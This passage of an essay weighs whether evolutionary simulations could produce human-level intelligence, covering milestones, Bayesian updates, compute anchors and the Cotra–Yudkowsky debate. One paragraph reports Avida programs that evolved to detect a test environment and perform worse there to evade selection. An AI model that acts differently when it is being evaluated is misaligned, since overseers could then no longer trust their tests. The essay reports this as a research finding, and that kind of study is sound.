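To turn the possibility claim into a budgeted claim, a proponent has to fix six things before the run. This invented example has learning as its milestone, which is far below human-level intelligence:

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| World | A grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells with food of two colors, one of them poisonous, where the poisonous color changes at random between generations |
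| Starting point | Agents with random neural networks that include a memory |
| Selection rule | Agents that gather enough energy reproduce, and nobody scores them |
| Budget | 10^22 FLOP per run |
| Milestone | Agents avoid the poisonous color after tasting it, whichever color it is |
| Probability | At least 30% of runs reach the milestone |

Suppose a team does 20 runs and no more than two reach the milestone. If the true rate were 30%, a result this poor would happen only about 3.5% of the time, so the claim is probably false. The test would take 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or a little over three weeks on 100 H100 chips.

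The proponent could blame the failure on a bad mutation rate, fix it and try again. That is reasonable, but the claim about the repaired design is a new one, and the original claim has still failed. A vague compute budget is a bigger problem, because the estimates that Ahuja and Schmidt collected for rerunning evolution range from 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP. A failed run of 10^45 FLOP would count against only the lower estimates.

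The test also depends on whether the probability is a success rate or a person's confidence. Anyone can check a success rate by repeating a small run. But someone who gives a single full-scale run a 10% chance of success expects it to fail, so its failure is only weak evidence against their estimate.

Sharma set two standards for Genesis, the system without a fitness function. The easier one required lasting genetic change, and some runs met it. The stricter one required complexity that keeps rising, and no run met it. To test the budgeted claim, researchers need standards like the stricter one that their own systems can fail.

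### A ladder of milestones

Since nobody can afford the full run, the milestones have to be abilities that might appear much earlier. A plausible ladder has five, each with a test and a simpler behavior that an observer could mistake for it:

| Milestone | Possible test | What could look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Reverse the meaning of a signal during an agent's life and see whether its behavior follows | An inherited reflex that works with both meanings |
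| Memory | Hide food, wait, and see whether the agent goes back for it | An agent that simply keeps facing the food |
| Tool use | Offer an unfamiliar object that could solve a familiar problem | An inherited routine for one kind of object |
| Social learning | Raise genetically identical agents with and without skilled companions | Agents that gather at the same food and then learn alone |
| Cumulative culture | Stop all genetic change and see whether skills still improve over generations | Each agent discovering the whole skill for itself |

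Lu and colleagues think the main evolutionary origin of human intelligence is cumulative culture, in which shared knowledge persists and keeps improving. They cite a simple model in which a small bias toward social learning is enough to start this process. If that is right, the top milestone may not be much harder to reach than the one below it. But models of that kind represent people statistically, and Lu and colleagues point out that none has produced agents capable of advanced reasoning.

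Reaching a milestone shows that one design can get that far with that budget, but not that it can go further. Shulman and Bostrom raised the same doubt about octopuses and crows. Failing to reach a milestone is weaker evidence than it seems if the milestones are in the wrong order. The order is based mostly on animals on Earth, and simulated creatures with no hands might develop culture without using tools.

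Designers can also build a milestone into a simulation by accident. In JaxLife, for example, rudimentary agriculture emerged, but every agent could make land fertile from the start, so selection only had to favor doing so at the right time and place. Agriculture would be much stronger evidence if it emerged in a world without that built-in action. One simple check is to give the same actions to a population in which survival is random. If the behavior appears there too, selection did not produce it.

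### How much a milestone should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. If the small run reaches the milestone, you multiply your odds that a full run would succeed by the probability of reaching it if the full run would succeed, divided by the probability of reaching it if the full run would fail. If the small run misses the milestone, you use the probabilities of missing it instead.

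Suppose you start with 10% confidence, which is odds of 1 to 9. You think a small run would reach social learning 80% of the time if the full run would succeed, and 20% of the time otherwise. Reaching it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. Missing it divides them by four, to 1 to 36, or 2.7%. The table compares this with two less useful milestones:

| Milestone | Chance of reaching it if the full run would succeed | Chance if the full run would fail | Confidence after reaching it | Confidence after missing it |
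|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demanding one | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| One that the designer mostly built in | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| One far beyond a run of this size | 2% | 0.1% | 69% | 9.8% |

Most failures so far belong in the last row, so each should lower confidence from 10% only to about 9.8%.

Milestones from the same ladder are not independent evidence. If populations that evolve learning nearly always go on to evolve memory, whether or not the full run would succeed, then reaching memory tells us almost nothing more about whether it would. Nobody has good values for the two middle columns, so people should write down their estimates before the run to avoid judging a milestone impressive or trivial afterward to suit their own view.

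### Experiments in which the failures are visible

The evolution of intelligence on Earth is a single result, and we could not have observed a failure. An experimenter can observe success or failure, because the experimenter exists whatever happens in the simulation. The star-beings in Neal's example are in the same position, because they were watching the Earth before anything evolved there.

Thirty runs of a simulation would shift the odds a long way between the two hypotheses from that discussion, that intelligence evolves in 1 world in 10 or in 1 in a million. If the hypotheses start at even odds and all thirty runs fail, the odds become about 24 to 1 in favor of the 1-in-a-million hypothesis, since thirty failures in a row have only a 4% chance if one run in ten succeeds. If at least one run succeeds, the odds become about 32,000 to 1 in favor of the 1-in-10 hypothesis. People who disagree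 about how to reason from their own existence can agree on these numbers.

Repeated failure also sets an upper limit on the success rate. If 1% of runs succeeded, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent runs would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So after 300 runs that all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of runs, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million failed runs.

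This limit applies only to that design and that budget, so it does not cover running the same world for ten times as long or running a different world on the same budget. A design with a low success rate can also still be useful. If each run has a 0.5% chance of success, there is about a 22% chance that all 300 runs fail, but another 600 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

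Repeating a program with different random numbers measures how often it succeeds, but can't reveal a mistake that all the runs share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes a simulation, in the narrow sense, as one algorithm written in one language and run on one machine. A second team that writes the same simulated world from scratch would provide a better check for such mistakes than another 300 runs of the original code.

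Biologists already use repetition in this way. In 1988, the microbiologist Richard Lenski, who also led the Avida study, founded twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell. *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke, 2014) uses the experiment as an example of how one set of organisms can support several kinds of inference. After 10,000 generations, three of the twelve populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than before. A single population would probably not have shown this. Even with twelve, the 95% interval for the proportion of populations in which it happens is roughly 9% to 53%.

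The way people report results can reintroduce selection effects. If a hundred teams each run a design once, and it works 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If teams publish only successes, readers may see one run and one success, much as we see one Earth. A team that adjusts its world until something works has the same problem, because the runs it used for tuning are poor evidence of how often the final design succeeds. It should settle on a design, announce how many new runs it will do, and report them all.

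With a fixed compute budget, running more simulations also means making each one smaller. Dividing 10^27 FLOP, the size of the largest reported language model training run, among 300 runs would leave about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for each. That is enough to learn a lot about the low milestones, but it is only 3 × 10^-17 of the evolution anchor.

### Curves of ability against compute

Researchers can afford only small runs, so they have to predict from a trend what larger ones would do. They can run one design at several budgets, each ten times the last, and plot how often it reaches a milestone. If the rate rises with budget, they should become more confident in the claim, and less so if it stays flat, at least for that design.

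Such curves reveal more about hard steps than Earth's history does. If a milestone requires n unlikely steps in sequence, the chance of reaching it, while small, grows as the nth power of the time available. Suppose 20 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone, and 160 of 10,000 do when the runs are twice as long. This eightfold (2^3) increase suggests three steps. Given sampling error, the true factor could be between 5 and 13, so two steps (a factor of 4) or four steps (a factor of 16) would fit poorly. The success rate also shows how hard the steps are in combination, which the dates of events on Earth do not.

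Small runs can help predict the result of a full-scale run only if the necessary steps sometimes happen in the small runs. Suppose that human-level intelligence requires one rare change, which happens on average once in every 10^35 FLOP of simulation. A test of 10^27 FLOP would have a 1 in 100 million chance of including it, while a full run of 10^41 FLOP would include it about a million times. If the change instead happened once in every 10^45 FLOP, the full run would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The small test would almost certainly look the same in both cases, so no analysis of it could distinguish them.

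A short period without change can be misleading. In one population of Lenski's bacteria, the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, increased by more than 25% over the next 100, and then stayed level for another 300. A forecast based on the first 300 generations would have predicted no increase in size. Parke reports that the researchers attributed such steps to rare beneficial mutations that spread quickly through the whole population.

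Rising curves can also mislead, because progress may stop at a level that no small run reaches. A reasonable safeguard is to forecast one step at a time, using runs of 10^20 to 10^23 FLOP to predict the result at 10^24 and publishing the prediction before doing the run. Several correct predictions in a row would justify some trust in the next one, but not much in a forecast fourteen orders of magnitude away.

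A team can use the extra compute for a larger world, more agents, bigger brains or more generations, and each may give a different curve. Some of these may help only in combination, as bigger networks and larger worlds did in Bejjani and colleagues' experiments.

### Late starts and missing ingredients

A team could skip most of evolution and test only its last part, much as Lu and colleagues tried to do with JaxLife.

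Starting the simulation late in evolution would save a great deal of compute, but not enough to make a full test feasible. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, or 2 × 10^14 seconds. Simulating a million individuals for that long, with brains at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s, would take about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. That is two millionths of the evolution anchor, but still about 200 million times the largest reported training run.

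If human-level intelligence evolved from an ape-like start, it would show that the last stage is feasible but leave the earlier ones untested. The result would also depend on where the starting creatures came from. Shulman and Bostrom worry that the nervous systems that usually evolve first may be ones that can't develop much further. If only 1 in 20 simulated worlds evolves a suitable kind, and the designer starts with that kind, an 80% success rate in the test would mean a rate of only 4% from the beginning. If the starting creatures had learned from human writing, the test would provide very little evidence about evolution.

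If a run that starts from a later stage of evolution fails, the result is also hard to interpret, because the designer may have chosen a starting creature that was an evolutionary dead end. Using several different starting creatures would help, especially if some came from earlier evolutionary runs.

Researchers can learn which parts of a simulated world matter by removing them one at a time. Lu and colleagues, for example, suggest disabling communication in JaxLife to see what changes. If a milestone disappears when a part is removed, that part is necessary in that design, and finding this out should raise confidence that the designers understand why their world works. If the milestone still appears, they can leave the part out and save compute. Sharma's sham runs, in which agents gave up resources for a chemical that had no effect, are a good model because they separate what a part does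 from the effect of the resources it uses.

Removing ingredients one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other, as the simpler functions that led to EQU did in Avida. Testing every combination would catch them, but the number of conditions doubles with each added ingredient. With ten ingredients, removing at most one at a time requires 11 conditions, while testing every combination requires 1,024. At 300 runs per condition, the totals are 3,300 and 307,200 runs.

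These tests cannot identify an ingredient that the simulated world never contained. If evolution needs something that no designer has thought of, the results of every removal experiment will look reasonable, but the simulation will still not reach the milestone above.

### Predicting what will evolve again

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined returning to the time before life began and letting history run again. He thought utterly different creatures might result. Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, proposed investigating such thought experiments with computer simulations. Researchers would run a suitable world many times and see which forms recur.

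Another test is to compare how often traits evolve in the simulation with how often they evolved on Earth. Before the runs, the designers list the traits they expect to evolve in most worlds and those they expect in few. On Earth, eyes and tool use evolved several times, and nervous systems apparently only once. If a simulation with similar conditions produced similar frequencies, it would probably have captured some of what makes a trait easy to evolve, and its success rate for intelligence would be better evidence about nature. If the frequencies were very different, the simulation would be a poor guide to Earth, although it might still produce intelligence in a different way.

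The designers, however, already know what happened on Earth. *Empiricism in Artificial Life* (Silverman and Bullock, 2004) explains the problem with an example from a book by John Casti. Casti wanted to know whether a football team that had unexpectedly won the Super Bowl had been lucky. He replayed the match many times in a video game, found that the same team usually won, and concluded that luck was not the explanation. But the programmers might have adjusted the game to match the real result or others like it, in which case Casti had measured their opinions of the teams.

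To guard against this, designers could make predictions about traits they had no chance to build in. They might tune a simulated world using what biologists know about eyes and then, before anyone has counted how often another trait evolved separately in nature, use the simulation to predict it.

### Whether a simulation is evidence at all

Some philosophers and modelers doubt that simulations can produce new facts about nature. *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) compares simulations with armchair thought experiments. In both, the consequences follow from the premises, but in a simulation it is not obvious how, so researchers have to investigate why the program behaved as it did. According to Silverman and Bullock, the reason for not counting such results as empirical data is that simulations are full of their creators' unexamined assumptions.

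This objection is strong against using a simulation to find out how hard it was for intelligence to evolve on Earth. It is much weaker against the budgeted claim, which is about what computers would do. That claim covers small evolutionary simulations, so running one produces relevant evidence. If 300 runs of a program fail, they show how that program behaves, whatever its author believed.

Silverman and Bullock also gave a partial reply, which is that ordinary experiments depend on assumptions too. Psychologists sometimes use magnetic pulses to disrupt a small area of a healthy brain, and treat the effects as a substitute for those of a stroke. They can't be sure that the two are alike, but the method is respectable because it starts with a real brain and there is an accepted account of what the pulses do. A computer has no such connection to life until somebody programs it. Silverman and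 Bullock therefore thought that artificial life needs a theory of why a suitable program counts as living rather than just resembling life.

Biologists may need such a theory, but the budgeted claim doesn't depend on one, because it concerns performance, and a program can perform as well as people without being alive. It is also debatable how artificial digital evolution is. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) argues that systems such as Avida simulate organic evolution in one sense but are instances of evolution in another. The International Society for Artificial Life's *Introduction to Digital Evolution* similarly argues that nobody would call the evolution of plants a simulation of the evolution of animals.

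Parke rejects the idea that experiments are always better evidence than simulations. When researchers infer from Lenski's bacteria that high mutation rates could evolve the same way in wild *E. coli*, it helps that the laboratory bacteria belong to the same species. But they also used sudden changes in the bacteria's cell size to suggest an explanation for sudden changes in the fossil record. That inference depends on shared conditions, such as a constant environment and rare beneficial mutations, and hardly at all on what the organisms are made of.

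The same reasoning applies when we use a small simulation to predict a large one. Even if both run identical code, the same factors must decide the outcome in both. If a small population stops improving because it eats all its food, we learn little about a larger world with plenty to eat, but if it stops because its networks have no memory, the larger world will have the same problem.

### Recognizing intelligence in an unfamiliar world

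Observers might not recognize intelligence even if a run produced it, because the creatures would have no human language and their senses and problems could be unlike ours. Bullock's *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds* draws on the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's law that inventing a system is easier than analyzing it. An engineer who designs a ball-catching machine part by part knows what each part does. If an evolutionary process designs the machine, the engineer can see that it catches balls but still has to work out how. With evolved creatures, an observer may not even know what they are trying to do.

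Measurements chosen in advance can overstate or understate a creature's abilities. A score can rise for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure, as JaxLife's measure of communication could. A clever creature may also fail a test because it can't perceive the objects involved, just as a person would fail a test that relied on echolocation.

Evolved programs can also adapt to the test. Parke describes researchers who wanted an Avida population that could not adapt. They ran a copy of each new mutant in a separate test environment, and if the mutation had improved its performance, they killed the mutant. The population kept adapting anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect inputs that occurred only in the test environment and to perform worse there. Selection will favor this behavior whenever test results affect which creatures survive, so milestone tests should not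 affect which ones reproduce.

The most convincing test would give the creatures problems that never occurred in their world, through senses and actions they already have. Hillis's boxes with switches and lights would suit this. Experimenters could build the same puzzle for people and compare the results. They could also test populations evolved without the suspected ability, to make sure the puzzle is not trivial. Passing many such puzzles would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing them would be weaker evidence of its absence, because the puzzles might suit human minds better than the creatures'.

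### Acting on a claim that nobody has validated

Bullock distinguishes between secure models, which rest on mature theory that everyone accepts, and insecure ones, which help to develop a theory. A program that checks whether a rug fits in a room is so secure that we would call it a calculation, but one that predicts whether the owners will like the rug is insecure because there is no agreed theory of taste. Climate models are not fully secure, but they are more secure for being based on the well-established physics of fluids, which is partly why they have informed policy before the future they describe arrives.

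Forecasts of a full evolutionary run have no comparable support. Researchers understand how selection spreads a useful mutation, but they have no accepted theory of when evolution levels off or what makes a brain design able to keep improving. It is reasonable to believe on general grounds that a large enough run could produce human-level intelligence, but for now a claim that a particular budget would be enough is reasonable only as a rough probability that the next experiment may change.

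A test can be worth paying for even when the full run is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a full run of some cheaper design would cost $100 billion and be worth $500 billion if it succeeded. At 10% confidence, it has an expected loss of $50 billion. Suppose also that a small test run costs $2 billion, and that the full run goes ahead only if the small run reaches the demanding milestone from the earlier table. The small run would reach it 26% of the time, and the full run would then succeed 31% of the time, so the plan has an expected gain of about $12 billion. If the test used the milestone that the designer mostly built in, reaching it would raise confidence only to 11%. The full run would still have an expected loss, so the test would be a waste of money.

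Precautions can make sense even when a run is too unlikely to succeed to be worth funding. The first confirmation that the method works would be the intelligence itself, so a team that waited for confirmation would have to decide how to contain or treat it after it existed. If a run has even a 1% chance of success, the effort of planning beforehand is small compared with the possible harm. In a world like Bejjani and colleagues' beach, the chance is so close to zero that no plan is needed.

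## Why proponents and sceptics reach different probabilities

Informed people have judged the evolutionary argument anywhere from probably right to hopeless, but they were often judging different claims. The best-known probability, Cotra's 90%, is mostly about other ways of building AI. One of her strongest critics expected human-level AI sooner than she did.

### The 90% estimate

Cotra gave a probability of about 90% that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She thought 75% was defensible, but could not see how anyone would defend 50% or lower. Most of the 90% comes from methods that need far less computation than evolution used:

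| What determines the computation needed | Typical estimate, in FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of learning, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
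| A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| All the computation in the evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these, because the task needs even more | Above 10^41 | 10% |

Task length matters because a model may have to finish a task before anyone can tell how well it did. If the task takes a year instead of a minute, each training example needs far more computation.

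Cotra thought 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough, for three reasons. Neural networks had already learned to recognize objects and control movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favored, with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. That is less computation than evolution used in a second, so the comparison implied that AlphaStar should be no more capable than a tiny jellyfish-like creature. A designer could also use smaller populations and less noisy tests than nature did. Finally, 10^41 FLOP would be enough to train a model more than eight orders of magnitude larger than those of 2020. Few experts had considered such a model, so she doubted that anyone could be confident it would fail.

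Only the point about populations and tests concerns evolution. AlphaStar is evidence about gradient descent, and the lack of expert opinion on enormous models doesn't favour either success or failure. The 90% estimate also depends on developers already having the data and simulated environments they need, and providing the environment is a large part of the problem for an evolutionary simulation.

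### Repeating natural selection

When Karnofsky wrote *Forecasting transformative AI*, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the funder that had asked Cotra for her report. He argued that even if human brains reason in some way that present methods cannot match, people should be able to rediscover whatever makes those brains special by essentially rerunning the whole history of natural selection. He called the evolution anchor very conservative, and noted that it still gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

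His argument works only if evolution on Earth was not unusually lucky and if the rerun includes a suitable world. The date also assumes that better algorithms will steadily reduce the computation needed, so it does not imply that anyone will perform 10^41 FLOP this century. Cotra's full forecast, which combined all the anchors, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*.

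Shulman and Bostrom, who gave no probability, thought that more efficient methods might have to cut the required computation by as many as thirty orders of magnitude before computers could repeat evolution's search. Computers have improved since 2012, but the largest reported training run, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, is still 14 to 24 orders of magnitude short of their corrected range. The 90% estimate is consistent with this gap, because a person can believe that 10^41 FLOP would be enough for some method and also that nobody will be able to rerun evolution.

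### Why nobody evolves software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) looked for software that had evolved from scratch without human help. He set a fairly low standard, counting any program that would take an average experienced programmer at least an hour to write. He found no published example that met this standard. The results that researchers described as matching human work were improved solutions to particular problems, not new software.

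One of Yampolskiy's examples is AI Programmer, a system that needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that prints "I love all humans". He thought "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a fairer title. That is too harsh. Blindly guessing fifteen extra characters, with 27 options for each, would multiply the number of attempts by about 3 × 10^21, but the number of generations grew only about a thousandfold, so selection was helping a great deal. However, the task was as easy as evolving a string of ones, because a partly correct message can score better than an entirely wrong one.

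Yampolskiy considered several explanations for the lack of success:

- The programmers made mistakes.
- The algorithms leave out something important about evolution.
- The simulated environments are too simple.
- Computers are too slow.
- Programs do not improve in small steps.
- Darwin's theory is incomplete or wrong.

He thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all made mistakes, and would consider giving up Darwin's theory only after ruling out every other explanation. He also thought environments were already rich enough, because the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are complex. But a complex environment helps only if smarter creatures survive better in it, and nothing about Second Life ensures that.

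In the end he blamed a lack of computing power, but he also wrote that the space of working programs is too large and too broken up for gradual improvement. Larger runs will help if the main problem is slow computers, but even an enormous increase in computation may achieve little if small improvements do not lead to working programs. This second problem is serious for ordinary computer code, where most random changes break something. It is probably less serious for neural networks, because a small change to one connection usually changes the behavior only slightly. His evidence is therefore weaker against simulations that evolve networks than against attempts to evolve code.

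To show how much computing power evolution had, Yampolskiy quotes an estimate by Mahoney that counts DNA instead of neurons. About 10^31 cells, with 10^6 base pairs each, copy themselves roughly every 10^6 seconds. Over 3 billion years, that comes to 10^48 copying operations, or about 10^50 operations if we include what cells do with their genes. This is an average of about 10^33 operations per second. Mahoney calculated that the world's computers would reach that speed by about 2080 if their speed grew tenfold every five years. They would still need 3 billion years to repeat the process at that speed, and doing it in one year would take almost another half century of growth.

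Systems such as AlphaEvolve can probably already produce programs that meet the one-hour standard, but only because a language model trained on human code writes the changes. This leaves open Yampolskiy's question, which is about evolution without that help.

### Whether one search predicts another

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole comparison with evolution. The essay is a dialogue, and in a scene set around 2006 a character adds up the computation in every brain before modern humans, gets 10^43 operations, and concludes that human-level AI is far away. Yudkowsky answered that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from the amount the other needed. As an analogy, he noted that a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once a computer can draw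 20 watts.

We can see why the energy comparison fails because we know something about how brains and computer chips use power. Yudkowsky argued that the other comparison would look just as silly if we knew how brains and future AI systems use computation. He also thought the error was predictable, because as people learn more about how to build intelligent machines, the most efficient known method tends to need less computation, so a figure based on evolution will be far too high.

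In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepted that 10^43 operations would be a poor central estimate but answered that the evolutionary figure is useful as a rough upper limit. If people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, they should not need more of it. He also said he would take the energy comparison seriously if it had worked as well as the computation one, for example if AI had gained insect-like abilities at about the time it used as much power as an insect.

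Yudkowsky and Karnofsky are closer than they seem, since an estimate that is predictably too high can still serve as an upper limit. Yudkowsky is right that such an estimate is little help in predicting when engineers will succeed by some other method. His objection is much weaker against an evolutionary simulation, which uses computation in roughly the way evolution did. Even then, evolution's total computation is an upper limit only if one planet's worth of evolution is usually enough and if the estimate includes the computation needed to simulate the world. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought that Yudkowsky would accept such a limit if it had the right level of detail, but would consider it too large to help with forecasting.

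### Three doubts multiplied

Suppose somebody plans an evolutionary simulation that starts with simple nervous systems and uses 10^41 FLOP in total. It will produce human-level intelligence only if human intelligence was not a fluke, a fairly coarse simulated world is enough, and the search succeeds within the budget. The table uses invented probabilities to show how a proponent and a sceptic can disagree so much about whether the simulation will work. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold.

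| Condition | Proponent | Sceptic | Sceptic's total after accepting the proponent's figure for this condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence was not a fluke | 90% | 40% | 2.3% |
| A coarse world is enough | 80% | 25% | 3.2% |
| The search succeeds within the budget | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| All three | 50% | 1% | |

None of the sceptic's figures is extreme, but the proponent's and sceptic's totals differ by a factor of 50. Conceding one point also changes the total little. A sceptic who fully concedes the point about the search still reaches only 7%.

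An onlooker who thinks the proponent and the sceptic are equally likely to be right could average their overall probabilities, which gives about 26%. Averaging their figures for each condition and then multiplying gives about 14%. The higher figure is correct if one of the two is right about everything, and the lower one if being right about one condition has nothing to do with being right about another. The correct figure is probably in between, because if there is a simple recipe for intelligence, evolution is less likely to have needed luck and a search is more likely to succeed.

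Multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions can also make a claim seem less likely than it is. Ten conditions with a probability of 80% each give a combined probability of only about 11%, so a sceptic can make almost anything seem unlikely by listing enough of them. The result can be too low if some conditions aren't necessary, or if meeting the earlier ones would make the later ones easier to meet.

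Proponents and sceptics disagree about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required, partly for philosophical reasons. People who accept the self-indication assumption have a strong reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, while others have to rely on evidence from octopuses, crows and the timing of life's history. A sceptic can accept all this evidence and still suspect that the final stage, from a mind like a crow's to human intelligence, needed a rare event.

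Proponents expect that a simulated world needs only a few important features of nature, while sceptics suspect that intelligence evolved in response to many features that nobody has identified. Commenters on Karnofsky's reply had a similar argument about AI in general. One thought that suitable data and environments might be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and that language models were a lucky case because so much text already existed. Another replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion more to employ 2,000 specialists for five years to build environments. That would probably be enough for many commercial tasks, but it is less reassuring for an evolutionary simulation, because the specialists would not know which features to include.

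Cotra's 10% chance of failure assumes that the data and environments are available. It therefore excludes this obstacle, which the second commenter thought it included. Somebody who sees only an 80% chance of getting the data and environments should lower her 90% chance of success to 72%.

Proponents argue that natural selection was a wasteful search and that a designer could easily avoid some of the waste. Sceptics can point out that simulations so far have levelled off early, and that the largest known savings come from replacing evolution with gradient descent. The budget of 10^41 FLOP must also cover simulating the world. Unless that takes very little computation, the search will have to be more efficient than nature's just to stay within the budget.

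### Who has to make the case

People also disagree about what to believe when there isn't enough evidence. Cotra and Yudkowsky each expected the other side to provide the missing evidence. Cotra asked what could justify a confident prediction that an enormous training run would fail, while Yudkowsky asked what could justify using evolution's total computation at all.

Karnofsky thought the forecast based on biological anchors was more likely to be too cautious than too bold, but he kept his own dates close to it because he prefers to be conservative about such surprising claims. This policy is reasonable, but it makes his published dates later than his reading of the evidence alone would suggest.

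Proponents and sceptics also start from different evidence. Yampolskiy started from decades of attempts to evolve software, all of which had failed by his standard, while Karnofsky started from the one process known to have produced human intelligence. Both starting points can mislead, because the failed attempts used a tiny fraction of evolution's computation, and if evolution had not produced intelligence on Earth, nobody would have been here to observe the failure.

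A commenter on Karnofsky's reply noted that the burden of proof may differ between a decision and a forecast. Someone who predicts that AI will arrive soon may owe others an argument, but someone who wants to delay preparing for it owes one too. Before paying for a full evolutionary simulation, we can reasonably ask for strong evidence that it would succeed. We can also ask for strong evidence that it would fail before running it without precautions, but neither demand is a reason to report a different probability.

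### What deep learning has changed

As of late 2026, AI systems prove new results in advanced mathematics and do a growing share of AI research, even though the largest reported training run used about 10^14 times less computation than the evolution anchor. Cotra claimed that 10^41 FLOP would be enough for systems that change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI systems have not yet had that effect, but this much progress with so much less computation makes her claim look considerably more plausible than it did in 2020.

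Her dates were less accurate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) examined why her forecast, centered on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. She predicted the growth in spending and hardware fairly well, but expected better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Computing also grew somewhat faster than she expected, so effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference of about 230 times over five years.

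Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on the estimate than on any other main part of the model. Yudkowsky argued that her rate of progress implied that someone using the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he found absurd.

The table of anchors assumes the methods of 2020, so we use the measured rate of efficiency gains to compare today's systems with it. If training became three times more efficient every year for six years, a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That lies between the anchors for a human lifetime and for a network that learns from short tasks. The evolution anchor is still more than 10^11 times larger.

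Alexander thought the forecast's basic approach had held up, because progress had mostly followed the growth in computation. He saw no sign of the radically new method that Yudkowsky had expected, but agreed that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner. A critic replied that a new method had arrived, since models now improve by reasoning at length before they answer. Whether this counts as radically new depends mostly on the definition. Yudkowsky had also suspected that a much larger model of GPT-3's type would not get much beyond what he expected of GPT-4. Today's systems are far more capable than that, but they rely on training methods that GPT-3 lacked, so they do not clearly prove him wrong.

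The critic mainly objected to the anchors themselves. Five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, usually give an answer within a factor of about five, because some errors cancel. This does not work if one guess has no connection to the thing being estimated, and the critic thought the nematodes were a plain example. That is a good reason not to use the evolution anchor as a central estimate, but a weaker objection to using it as an upper limit, because an upper limit can be far above the true value and still be correct.

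Alexander's retrospective found that the evolution anchor hardly affected the forecast, which barely changes if we drop every anchor except a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. (He also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, although Cotra's figure is 10^41.) The forecast's successes and failures are therefore almost no evidence about whether evolution would work on a computer.

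One premise of the argument from problem difficulty is that if evolution could produce intelligence fairly easily, engineers would not find it extremely difficult either. Shulman and Bostrom noted that this premise needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and deep learning now provides a great deal of it.

It is much weaker evidence about evolution from scratch, partly because gradient descent is a different kind of search. Selection may take far too long to solve many problems that gradient descent can solve, or may never find a useful first step.

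The training data matter at least as much, because they came from people who had already evolved intelligence and developed mathematics. A model trained on proofs does not have to discover why proofs are useful. Counting the evolution of those people as part of the training would bring the total back to about 10^41 FLOP.

We can separate the two advantages by comparing systems that have both, one or neither. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself.

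| Method of search | With human text | Without human data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Advanced mathematics and research | AlphaZero, better than any person at a few board games |
| Evolution without gradients | A weak language model trained with EGGROLL | Simple simulated creatures, some of which can learn associations |

The comparison is rough because researchers have spent far more money and computation on the systems that use gradients. Still, every impressive result in the table depends on gradients, and the only system with broad abilities also learned from people. An evolutionary simulation that starts with simple nervous systems has neither advantage.

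Deep learning should still make a sceptic slightly more optimistic. Simple learning rules produced a wide range of abilities once networks were large enough, which suggests that workable designs for intelligence are not extremely rare. If this raised the sceptic's probability that human intelligence was not a fluke from 40% to 50%, their overall probability would rise from 1% to 1.25%. The same success makes a full test less likely, since a company that can build highly capable systems with gradient descent has little reason to pay for an evolutionary simulation.
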